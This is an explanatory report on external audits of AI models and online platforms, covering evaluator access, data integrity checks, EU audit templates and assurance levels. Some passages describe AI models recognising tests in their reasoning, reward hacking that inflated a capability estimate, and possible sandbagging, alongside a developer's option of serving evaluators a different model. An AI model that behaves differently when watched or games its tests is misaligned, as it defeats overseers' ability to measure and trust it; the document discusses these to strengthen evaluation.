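Access improved slowly after 2024. According to Brundage and colleagues, the deepest access that outside evaluators were known to have had by January 2026 consisted of queries, some internal documents, one staff interview, versions of a model without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and private assurances from the company on specific points. Evaluators rarely, if ever, got access to training data or model internals.

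Written reasoning (reasoning traces) was probably the most useful addition, because it can reveal that a model has identified a task as a possible test. The evaluators METR and Apollo Research have used these traces in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. The private assurances are weaker evidence. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results, an assurance METR had to take on trust.

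Evaluators often had less time than the rules envisage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that the institute's lightest, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and that its most thorough tests, in which experts attack the model, can take several weeks. A week is therefore barely enough for the lightest tests.

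Evaluators also lose some of that time to practical problems. Brundage and colleagues mention very low query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. With a longer testing window, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the evaluator tested. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

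The code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means for a given model. Charnock and colleagues suggest queries and basic information for minor updates, partial access to internals for models with significantly greater capabilities, and full access where a release decision depends on the result. By that standard, most evaluators of frontier models in 2025 had the level of access suggested for minor updates. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic since October 2026 have much more access.

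### How limited data distorts a fairness audit

Auditors of systems that make decisions about people need data about those people, and companies often limit access to it to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to measure how much these limits matter. They used public records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend within three years and another to predict who had public health insurance.

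The researchers set aside 30% of each data set for the audit. They first measured the model's racial disparity with complete data and used the 95% confidence interval as a baseline. Then they made the data worse and counted how many of the new estimates still fell within that interval. They repeated this for versions of the data with an artificially large disparity.

One study compared three levels of access. At the first, the auditor gets only counts for each group, such as how many Black parolees the model wrongly predicted would reoffend. At the second, the auditor gets individual records and the model's predictions. At the third, the auditor gets the records but no predictions, and has to train a copy of the model.

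| Data the auditor received | Estimates within the baseline range |
|---|---|
| Counts from the full sample, with random noise added for privacy (ε = 0.5) | 100% |
| Records and predictions, with 70% of the records removed | 68% on average |
| Records and predictions, with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% on average |
| Records without predictions, with the same 1% missing | 25% on average |
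| Synthetic records | 8% at most |

The noise in the first row comes from differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to tell whether any one person's record is in the data. A lower ε means more noise and more privacy. The counts remained accurate unless ε was extremely low or the sample was small.

Small samples of individual records could even reverse the result. In one test, the recidivism model disadvantaged Black parolees by 7 percentage points, but in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records it appeared to disadvantage white parolees instead. With 500 records, this happened in 25% of samples.

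Missing columns are harder for an auditor to notice. If the company removes some of the columns that the model uses, the model's predictions change when the auditor runs the remaining data through it. The measurements became unreliable when only two or three of the least important columns were missing for health insurance, and five to seven for reoffending. Where the disparity was large, missing columns made it look smaller.

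Synthetic data did worst. It consists of artificial records that statistically resemble the real ones, so the company can share it without exposing anyone. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair however large the real disparity was. This is a reason to distrust the "test data" that New York City accepts in hiring audits if that data is synthetic.

These percentages overstate how often an auditor would reach the wrong conclusion, because an estimate can fall outside the baseline range and still point in the right direction. Zaccour and colleagues found that serious misreadings were very unlikely when the auditor had a reasonably large, complete sample of real records. But they assumed that the company supplied its data honestly. This assumption matters most for counts, which were the most accurate data in the simulations but are the hardest to check, because the auditor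 cannot examine any of the cases behind them.

Counts can still be good evidence against the organisation that supplied them, because it has little reason to invent figures that incriminate it. An auditor should want to check favourable figures, however. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts when it examined how the tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had treated different groups. Its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

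### How to detect selective or altered data

A company can mislead an auditor by leaving out records, even if every record it provides is genuine. Suppose a hiring tool scored 5,000 men and 5,000 women and selected 2,000 of the men and 1,500 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. If the company leaves out 313 of the rejected women, the women's rate rises to 32% and the ratio to 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. An auditor could inspect every remaining record and find nothing wrong.

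Comparing totals would expose this. The company supplied 9,687 records, but the server log should contain 10,000 requests for a score, and the vendor may have charged for 10,000. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as duplicate applications, but the company should be able to list the missing cases and let the auditor check them.

The company may control the log too. One protection is for the company to deposit a hash of each day's log with an outsider. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Months later, the auditor can recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited one to check whether anyone has edited the log since. This doesn't prove that the original entries were true, and it works only if the company began depositing hashes before the audit.

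Auditors can also find missing records by collecting complaints directly from users and looking for them in the company's files. A random sample from the company's own list cannot include complaints the company has deleted from it. If the company removed 10% of complaints at random, 30 complaints collected from users would have a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing from the files (1 − 0.9³⁰).

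Outside researchers already collect evidence from the people affected. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and pricing, used data that drivers had requested from the company under data protection law. Uber still supplied the data, but the drivers could compare it with their own experience. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes similar "data donation" for systems that outsiders cannot query, such as those only an organisation's staff can use. Volunteers are rarely typical of everyone affected, so their data is better for finding gaps in a company's records than for calculating a rate.

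To check the system itself, the auditor can run some of the supplied inputs through the live version and compare the results. Some of these tests should come from an ordinary customer account that the company does not recognise as the auditor's, because a system can be set up to behave differently when it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's cars, for example, used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect official emissions tests, and ran the pollution controls properly only during those tests.

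Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an AI developer could cheat more easily. It usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own servers, so it could give the evaluator one version and customers another. Brundage and colleagues suggest asking both versions the same questions and comparing the statistical "signatures", or patterns, in their answers. But a mismatch does not prove deceit, because providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded.

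### Michigan, where a vendor held the evidence

All these checks are harder when the auditee does not hold its own records. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' filings and federal databases and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the state's Auditor General reviewed over 22,000 of the system's fraud determinations and found no fraud in 93% of them. In 2024 the state settled a class action covering about 3,000 claimants for $20 million.

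Kalkar and colleagues blame the agency's dependence on its vendor for impeding state audits. The agency has acknowledged that dependence, though in another context. In *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), its reply to a state audit, it complained that an ageing system and "vendor dependence" had limited its ability to make necessary changes. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), it promoted a $78 million replacement partly because the new system would give it easier access to its own data.

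Between 5 April and 19 May 2020, a system developer's mistake allowed the agency to pay claims on the day they arrived, before its fraud-detection program had processed them. An auditor who tested that program on sample claims might have found that it worked perfectly, because the fault was that payments could precede fraud checks. To detect this, the auditor would need logs with the times of each payment and each fraud check, and perhaps only the vendor could extract them.

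An auditor in this position can ask for a read-only account and run searches directly, so that vendor staff do not choose what to extract. They can also compare the vendor's records with bank payments and the letters claimants received. If the vendor still refuses, it seems fair to count the missing evidence against the agency, even if the agency is sincere in saying it cannot supply it, because it signed a contract that left it unable to answer for its own decisions.

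### Protecting the company's secrets and the auditor's tests

Both sides have good reasons for secrecy. A company wants to protect its weights, training methods and customers' data, while an auditor wants to keep test questions out of the model's training. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side requires something the other wants to keep private.

The second overlap arises because the easiest way for a company to check that an auditor is not misusing an unprotected model is to monitor the queries. These contain the test questions, which the company has no real need to read. Some developers offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which means they keep no record of the queries, but an auditor may have no way to verify this. For this reason, the creators of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld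 the fully private set.

The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline even to promise that they will not train on them.

Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse. After an early evaluation by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would prefer to give evaluators more information about the model, even if they spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. That seems right for tests the evaluator will reuse, but discussing a one-off attack afterwards carries less risk.

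The simplest remedy is to let the auditor read sensitive files in a secure room on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop, without taking copies. The equivalent for a model is an interface that lets the auditor run almost any analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Both arrangements protect the company well, but they do not keep the auditor's tests confidential, since whoever monitors the laptop can read them.

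Limiting who sees sensitive information can protect both the developer and the auditor. The AI Security Institute limits each evaluation to a named list of staff and uses code names for the companies and the tests. A developer could similarly let a small security team watch the auditor's queries and forbid it to share them with the people who train models. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to keep the two groups apart.

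Privacy-preserving computation aims to reduce that need for trust. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The company loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. The chip runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results both sides agreed to share. Anthropic and the British institute have tested this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues note that an early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

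Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the model. Existing proposals for using it in audits assume that the company can see the auditor's tests, so they protect the model but not the tests. A neutral intermediary with access to both could protect them without new technology, if the company and the auditor could agree on one. For now, secure rooms and restricted teams are more practical for most audits, especially when the auditor does not know in advance what to look for.

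### OpenAI's recommendations for valid tests

Even with full access and genuine data, a test may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives a developer's view of how to avoid this. OpenAI wants each report to state whether the test measures what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. The right set-up depends on which of these the test is meant to measure.

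Much of the advice concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. A model may fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one. Results also depend on the computing budget. When the British institute raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A score from such a test is only a lower bound on what the model can do. To compare models, though, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.

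OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for five things that can distort a score:

- Reward hacking, in which the model exploits a shortcut in the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered this to about 6 hours after discounting such shortcuts.
- Refusals, which can hide an ability that the model has.
- Contamination, which also occurs if the model can look up the answers during the test.
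- Broken problems, such as a task with a missing file.
- Sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly. Apollo found little sign of this in GPT-5.5's answers. But in 52% of the samples from that test, the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an evaluation.

The advice is sound, and the GPT-5.4 example shows that following it can also produce a less alarming result, which developers will generally welcome. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models in Codex, its own programming tool. This is reasonable because people will use the models there, as long as evaluators remain free to build a stronger test setup.

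OpenAI says more about what evaluators should report than about what developers should provide. It promises guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and reasoning traces where evaluators need them to detect deception or sandbagging. It sets no minimum testing time and offers no access to weights or training data. Evaluators with access to the training data could search it for leaked test questions instead of trying to infer a leak from the model's answers.

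## Evidence and standard templates

Even when an auditor has good access and uses valid tests, outsiders benefit little if the report doesn't show how the auditor reached the conclusion. Readers should be able to trace the reasoning from the criterion to the procedure used to check it, the resulting evidence, and the conclusion the auditor drew.

When someone sends Larkline, an invented platform, a notice about an illegal post, it must tell that person its decision "without undue delay", which Larkline defines as within 24 hours. The auditor picks 200 notices at random, compares the time of each decision with the time of the answer, and finds that 23 people got a late answer or none, so it concludes that Larkline broke its duty. If the report gave only the conclusion and the number 23, readers could not tell whether Larkline fails 23 times in 200 or 23 times in 200,000.

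### Checking controls and testing outcomes

The easiest way to examine this duty is to confirm that a control exists, by reading Larkline's policy and looking at the software setting that sends the answers. To find out whether the control operates, the auditor needs records from the whole year. If a compliance officer has to review a list of unsent answers every Monday, the auditor might choose 20 Mondays and look for proof that the officer reviewed the list and followed up on the unsent answers. Auditors call this control-based testing. In substantive testing, they examine the outcome, for example by matching individual notices to answers, or by sending notices from test accounts and checking whether answers arrive.

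The results can disagree. The officer may do every review faithfully while the list omits people without an account who sent a notice. Or all the answers in a sample may be on time, even though nobody at Larkline would notice if the software broke next week.

Auditors rely on controls partly because a large platform makes far too many decisions for anyone to check one by one. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, compares platform audits with bank audits, in which the auditor examines a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious activity and does not review each transaction. But Zornetta points out that financial auditors have standards developed over decades, while platforms still use different metrics and reporting formats.

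Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436, auditors must test the platform's controls for every duty and analyse information about whether it complied. They have to test compliance directly, such as through measurements or experiments, only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider the tests necessary. Otherwise, they can follow the rules without, for example, sending test notices to see how the platform handles reports of illegal content.

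Some first-round audits did little more than this. Holznagel quotes EY's report on Facebook, in which EY checked the duty to confirm receipt of a notice by inspecting "a submission" and found that a confirmation went out automatically. This shows that the mechanism worked once, but a single check of Larkline's notices would probably have missed its problem. Bulk testing is feasible, since testers sent platforms large numbers of notices under NetzDG, an earlier German law.

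### The audit-report template, field by field

Auditors under the Digital Services Act must use the template in the European Commission's *Annexes to Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). It has these parts:

| Part | What the auditor fills in |
|---|---|
| A. General information | The service and its provider, with address and contact; each duty and voluntary commitment audited, with the period covered; start and end dates of the audit |
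| B. Auditor | Organisations involved; each team member's name, employer, email address and work; qualifications; declaration of interests; auditing and quality standards followed |
| C. Summary | Main findings; overall opinion; a conclusion for each duty and commitment; reasons for any missing opinion |
| D.1. Each legal duty | The full chain from criterion to conclusion |
| D.2. Conduct of the audit | Whether the provider cooperated; how a firm that also did the previous audit stayed objective |
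| E. Voluntary codes | The same fields as D.1, for each commitment |
| F. Outside parties consulted | Name, contact, dates and what they contributed |
| G. Other information | Anything else, such as inherent limitations |
| Signatures and annexes | Who signs for which part; the engagement agreement; the analysis of audit risks; proof of independence and expertise; documentation and results of tests |

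(The platform answers any recommendations on a separate template.)

Most of the substance belongs in D.1, which the auditor repeats for every duty. It must be detailed enough for someone with no connection to the audit to understand the findings, and it has fields for:

- the conclusion and the reasons for it, with recommended measures and a timeframe if the conclusion is not fully positive;
- the criteria and the materiality threshold, which is the size of error that would reasonably affect the conclusion;
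- the procedures, the reasons for choosing them (including the size of any sample and how the auditor drew it), changes made along the way, and the results;
- the evidence, with its type and source, when the auditor collected it, and the period it refers to;
- how the auditor reached reasonable assurance;
- anything the auditor could not examine or reach a conclusion on, and why;
- notable changes to the system during the year, and how the auditor allowed for them;
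- other observations.

An auditor who filled in all of this carefully would produce a very good report. The dates are especially useful, because a screenshot from August is weak evidence about the previous October. The main weakness is that results and evidence have separate fields, with nothing linking a particular result to a particular document. An auditor can list eight procedures in one box and "policies, system records and interviews" in another, leaving readers to guess which evidence goes with which procedure.

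### Comparability in the first two rounds

The Commission wanted the template to give reports a "comparable format", and readers can now compare the conclusions fairly easily. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) sorts the conclusions of 23 reports by legal duty, which would have taken a lot of work if each auditor had used its own format. Most of those reports also had a single table of conclusions, an improvement on the first round.

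The methods are much harder to compare. KPMG found that some auditors gave a table of their testing methods, while others did not consistently specify whether they had relied on controls, substantive tests or both. Where auditors did specify their methods, practice varied a lot. Booking.com's auditor used mostly substantive tests. Zalando's auditor never considered the company's controls sufficient to support a conclusion, so it always did at least some substantive testing. Auditors also had no consistent approach to the protection of minors. Two platforms can therefore get the same conclusion on the same duty after quite different amounts of direct testing. The template has room for auditors to describe their methods, but only as free text.

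Some auditors also left gaps in the simpler fields. KPMG had to infer the overall opinion for Snapchat, Stripchat and Pornhub from the conclusions on individual duties. The auditors of Stripchat and Wikipedia gave one conclusion per article of the law, even for articles that contain several duties. Auditors had to cover the code of conduct on hate speech for the first time. Seven platforms had signed it, but only five reports included results for it.

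KPMG audited TikTok in the first round and sells this kind of work, so it is not neutral. But its criticisms are more believable because they are of its own profession.

Two audits of X show how much the layout alone can vary. FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) follows the official template section by section. BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025) puts the test procedures and their results in one appendix and the template in another, which starts about 60 pages later. To see how the testing changed between the two years, a reader has to rearrange one report to match the other.

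Readers outside the industry have found the risk and audit reports hard to read. In Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports*, one participant called them compliance documents that are "complex and hard to parse" and doubted they would serve all the purposes civil society had hoped for, though careful readers could still learn a lot from them.

Audit reports can also put important qualifications far from the conclusions they affect. Holznagel found that EY's report on YouTube states, under "Inherent limitations", that EY gives no form of assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Someone who read only the table of conclusions would probably assume that a positive result on recommender systems did provide this assurance.

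### An academic reading of four platform audits

The most detailed study of how auditors handled algorithms is *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026). It covers the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages, and focuses on three duties that need some technical checking. Two of the researchers read every report independently. The team then recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusion for each of the 12 combinations of platform and duty, and settled disagreements by discussion.

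| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not confirm that the options worked throughout the year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", with no method or figure | Accepted the age users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | The study gives only KPMG's lack of a conclusion on a related duty |
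| Target no ads using sensitive data | Found that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the data | Tested that a filter blocks ads containing banned keywords |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that the methods were inconsistent and often technically shallow. The advertising row supports this best. All three methods check a rule or a control, and none measures who sees the ads. An advertiser that can't select "HIV-positive" might reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in a particular clinic, which a keyword filter would not detect.

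They also found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. If this pattern were general, auditors would have a reason not to disclose what they could not verify. But three of the four reports came from EY, so the pattern may only reflect the habits of two firms. The sample also leaves out X, whose auditor took a different approach from the large accounting firms.

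Solarova and colleagues write that Meta's definition of a minor "effectively circumvented" technical assessment, which seems slightly harsh. A company that shows no ads to users it knows are minors does comply for those users, but it is unclear how many children give a false age. EY's report would have been more useful with an estimate of that number.

The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, so the accuracy figure missing from EY's report may be in a confidential annex. If it is, only the Commission can trace how EY got from the criterion to its conclusion.

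According to Solarova and colleagues, the deeper problem is the auditors' methods. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Its techniques are inspecting documents, watching a process, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties and repeating a procedure. These suit an accounting control that stays the same until somebody changes it, but recommender systems keep learning from new data. A platform's own description of its system may also be wrong. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

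One proposal is for auditors to simulate users and record how the system responds. To check the rule on minors, for example, an auditor could create pairs of accounts that watch the same videos, one with a stated age of 15 and the other 25, and check whether the ads shown to the younger account follow its interests. Simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and the result covers only the days of the test, but it would still be better evidence than a screenshot of the settings page.

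### One finding, written up twice

Two auditors could record the Larkline finding very differently while using the same template. All the details below are invented:

| Field | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion and threshold | The text of Article 16(5) | Larkline must tell senders its decision "without undue delay". Its benchmark is 24 hours, which the auditor considers a plausible reading. A failure rate above 5% is material. |
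| Procedure | Inspected the policy and a sample of notices | The auditor drew 200 notices at random from the full index of 48,210 for the year, and sent 20 test notices, five by each route (web or mobile, with or without an account). |
| Results | Exceptions noted in certain instances | 23 of 200 failed (11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 17%). Of these, 22 came by mobile from people without an account, who got no answer, and one answer was three hours late. All five test notices sent by mobile without an account also got no answer. The other 15 got one in time. |
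| Evidence | Policies, system records, interviews | E1: index of notices, which staff exported on 12 January while the auditor watched. E2: decision and email logs for the 200 notices. E3: records from the test accounts, 14 to 16 January. |
| Not examined | Left blank | Whether the fault existed before the audited year |
| Conclusion | Negative | Negative. E2 puts the failure rate above 5%, and E3 shows that the fault continued into January. |
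| Recommendation | Strengthen controls over notifications | Within 30 days, send answers to people who use the mobile form without an account, and add them to the weekly list of unsent answers. |

Both entries give the same conclusion, and a hurried regulator might accept either. But with the better entry, Larkline's engineers could find the fault in an afternoon, and next year's auditor could repeat the test. A critic could also challenge the entry, perhaps by objecting that 24 hours is too generous.

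The better entry is several times as long, which is a problem when an audit covers 90 requirements and readers already complain about length. Auditors could put the criterion, main numbers and conclusion on one line of a summary table and move the rest to an annex or spreadsheet.

### Templates for tests of AI models

Evaluators of AI models have no compulsory format like the Commission's, but researchers have proposed several. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, designed one for the context of an evaluation. It has six headings:

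- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated and why, and what would make the result obsolete, such as further training of the model;
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, computing power, time and funding they had;
- the integrity of the process, meaning how somebody chose and paid the evaluators;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

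Under every heading, the evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. Staufer and colleagues derived the card from 25 earlier works and refined it through structured interviews with ten experts about reporting practices.

They then scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access (0.35) and integrity (0.15).

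Seven of these documents came from METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute, and all seven scored zero on integrity. Most of the others were developers' reports on their own models, where a question about who chose and paid the evaluator may seem odd. But these outside evaluators also left out the facts a sceptical reader would probably want first, which they could have given in two sentences. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that admits nobody reviewed it and explains why gets full marks for that item.

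STREAM is narrower and more technical, with a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, how the testers elicited the model's best performance, the results, a baseline (usually human experts), and the interpretation.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to developers' reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, and the companies could comment on the results. The reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

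Each report had useful details that another lacked. On a virology test that all three developers used in some form, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19.

Some omissions changed what readers would conclude:

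- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others. (For one test, the human score came from a harder version.)
- OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct answer. In that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress may have come from an easier format.
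- Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without an example, so readers could not tell whether they tested simple recall or planning.

None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. Sample questions can be dangerous to publish, but OpenAI had earlier published one with the sensitive parts blanked out. Developers have little excuse for not specifying what would disprove their conclusion, because they can state in advance that, for example, a score above the expert average would count as dangerous.

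A third proposal, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), uses "assurance" to mean a constructive examination that can start during development. The paper sets five requirements. Assurance should look at both the process and its outcomes, cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved (including the people affected), give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works.

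One prototype for assessing AI systems consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a report template and a "maturity matrix". Each row of the matrix describes a property of the system, which the assessor grades against best practice. An agency using an AI housing tool, for example, would learn more from a grade for how well it monitors the tool than from a pass or fail.

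Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts about the prototype. They found problems specific to each system and concluded that the method was usable but needed more flexibility and careful timing. The results are encouraging but very early, because the prototype's designers also ran the trials. A stricter trial would have two outside teams grade the same system separately and compare their grades. "Third party" is also used loosely here. An assessor only has to be outside the team that builds and runs the system, so another department of the same company might qualify.

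The Commission's template covers the auditor's interests, contract and evidence, most of which the model evaluators omitted. STREAM covers technical details that an accountant might not think to request. An auditor of a frontier developer could combine the two by using the Commission's fields for each requirement and attaching a STREAM checklist to each relevant test.

### Versions for different readers and what redaction may remove

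A platform may remove confidential information from the public version of a Digital Services Act audit, along with details that would create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. Regulators still get the complete text. Holznagel stresses that this rule permits cuts only to the published text and does not allow auditors to skip any of the work.

Two versions are probably too few for AI systems that one company builds and another uses. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is a deployer, and it needs to know more than the public about when the model fails, but it has no need for the developer's training methods. A sensible division would have four versions:

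| Version | Main readers | What it contains | What the auditee or auditor may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The auditee's board and compliance staff | All findings, evidence and test results | Reusable test questions; names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| Regulator | Enforcement agencies | The full version, the auditor's withheld material, and the reason for each public cut | Nothing relevant to compliance |
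| Deployer | Companies that use the system | Versions and uses tested, failure rates, conditions for safe use | Trade secrets; working attacks |
| Public | Everyone else | Criteria, methods, sample sizes, results and conclusions | The same, plus personal data and security details |

The deployer version is the least developed. Customers often have to rely on the public report or on whatever the vendor agrees to share, and the vendor has an incentive to share the flattering parts.

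Redactions in the public version should never hide what the auditee had to do to pass. By that standard, TikTok's redaction of its definition of "directly and easily accessible", which Chapman noted, is hard to defend, because anyone with the app can see the menus it describes. Redacting a list of the signals TikTok uses to catch fake accounts would be easier to defend, because spammers could use the list to avoid detection.

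It also helps if the auditor marks each cut, gives the reason, and tells readers whether the conclusion depends on the missing material, as METR did in its report on Anthropic. When a developer withheld a detail because it was sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted the STREAM criterion as met if a third party attested to the detail. Readers still have to trust the third party, but they no longer depend on the developer alone. To protect personal details, Staufer and colleagues suggest describing the evaluators' backgrounds anonymously and as a group. A report might state, for example, that two of five team members had previously worked for the developer.

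### Whether templates reward paperwork

None of these studies measured whether a template makes audits more accurate or cheaper, so the argument for templates rests partly on common sense. They seem most useful for preventing omissions. Most of the facts missing from the model reports, such as who paid or how human experts scored, would take a sentence or two to supply, and leaving a box blank is embarrassing. Templates have helped less with comparing audits so far, because auditors fill the same boxes with different kinds of work. Templates may also save money. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations cannot afford to design their own method.

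KPMG's review partly supports the objection that a template rewards whoever produces the best documents. Many of the auditors' remarks in the second round were about missing approvals, informal procedures and thin records, which a platform can correct by writing more. When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment, it inspected the scoring criteria, but Holznagel found no clear sign that it had questioned them. According to Solarova and colleagues, the reports on Facebook and Instagram had nearly identical methods and conclusions on the recommender duty, although people use the two services differently.

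KPMG notes that some online marketplaces documented their random product checks so poorly that auditors struggled to verify them, leaving open whether the checks had taken place. But an auditor can fill in the procedures box in the Commission's template after either an afternoon's reading or a month of experiments, and the reading is much cheaper.

A small change to the template would show whether the auditor tested compliance or only read the platform's policy. For each duty, the template could require the auditor to state how many cases it tested directly (zero if it only read the policy), how many of those failed, and whether the auditor or the platform chose them.

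## Opinions and levels of assurance: what an audit conclusion claims

A platform can get a positive conclusion on a duty whether its auditor tested 200 cases or mostly read policies. Either way, the auditor is supposed to state how much confidence the conclusion carries, which is called the assurance level. Readers also need to know which questions the auditor declined to answer. In the first platform audits, the largest gaps concerned duties under investigation and how algorithms work, and these gaps don't count as failures.

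### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two levels of assurance, limited or reasonable. For limited assurance, an auditor mostly asks questions, reads documents and looks for anything odd, then concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the company broke the rules. For reasonable assurance, the auditor needs enough evidence to state that the company complied or that it did not.

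The Digital Services Act requires reasonable assurance on every duty. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation defines reasonable assurance as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Its recitals add that the auditor should be highly confident that no omission, misrepresentation or error went undetected.

The Regulation doesn't give a number for "high". Where a duty covers many similar cases, such as complaints, the auditor can use the sample size to calculate how likely a given failure rate is to go unnoticed. But many duties don't produce cases to sample. Reviewing more files won't prove that a platform's measures against election disinformation are reasonable, and an auditor who claims high confidence about that is relying largely on professional judgment.

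### What each conclusion means

The Regulation allows an auditor to reach one of three conclusions about a duty, or no conclusion if the report explains why. Auditors call reaching no conclusion a disclaimer of opinion.

| Conclusion | What the auditor claims | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Whether there were errors too small to affect the conclusion |
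| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements | Whether the comments are trivial, until they read them |
| Negative | The platform did not comply | How much harm the failure did |
| Disclaimer | Nothing, for a stated reason | Whether the platform complied |

An auditor can give a positive conclusion despite finding errors, as long as they fall below a materiality threshold the auditor set before testing. The audit firm Forvis Mazars, responding to the draft rules, wanted the Commission or an independent body to set these thresholds. The final Regulation left them to the auditors, so a 4% failure rate could pass at one platform and fail at another.

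A conclusion of "positive with comments" can mean that the platform complied but could improve its paperwork, or that it complied with its own benchmark, about which the auditor has reservations. This conclusion is most common where the duties are vaguest. KPMG found that 45% of second-round reports gave it on the duty to assess systemic risks and 43% on the duty to reduce them.

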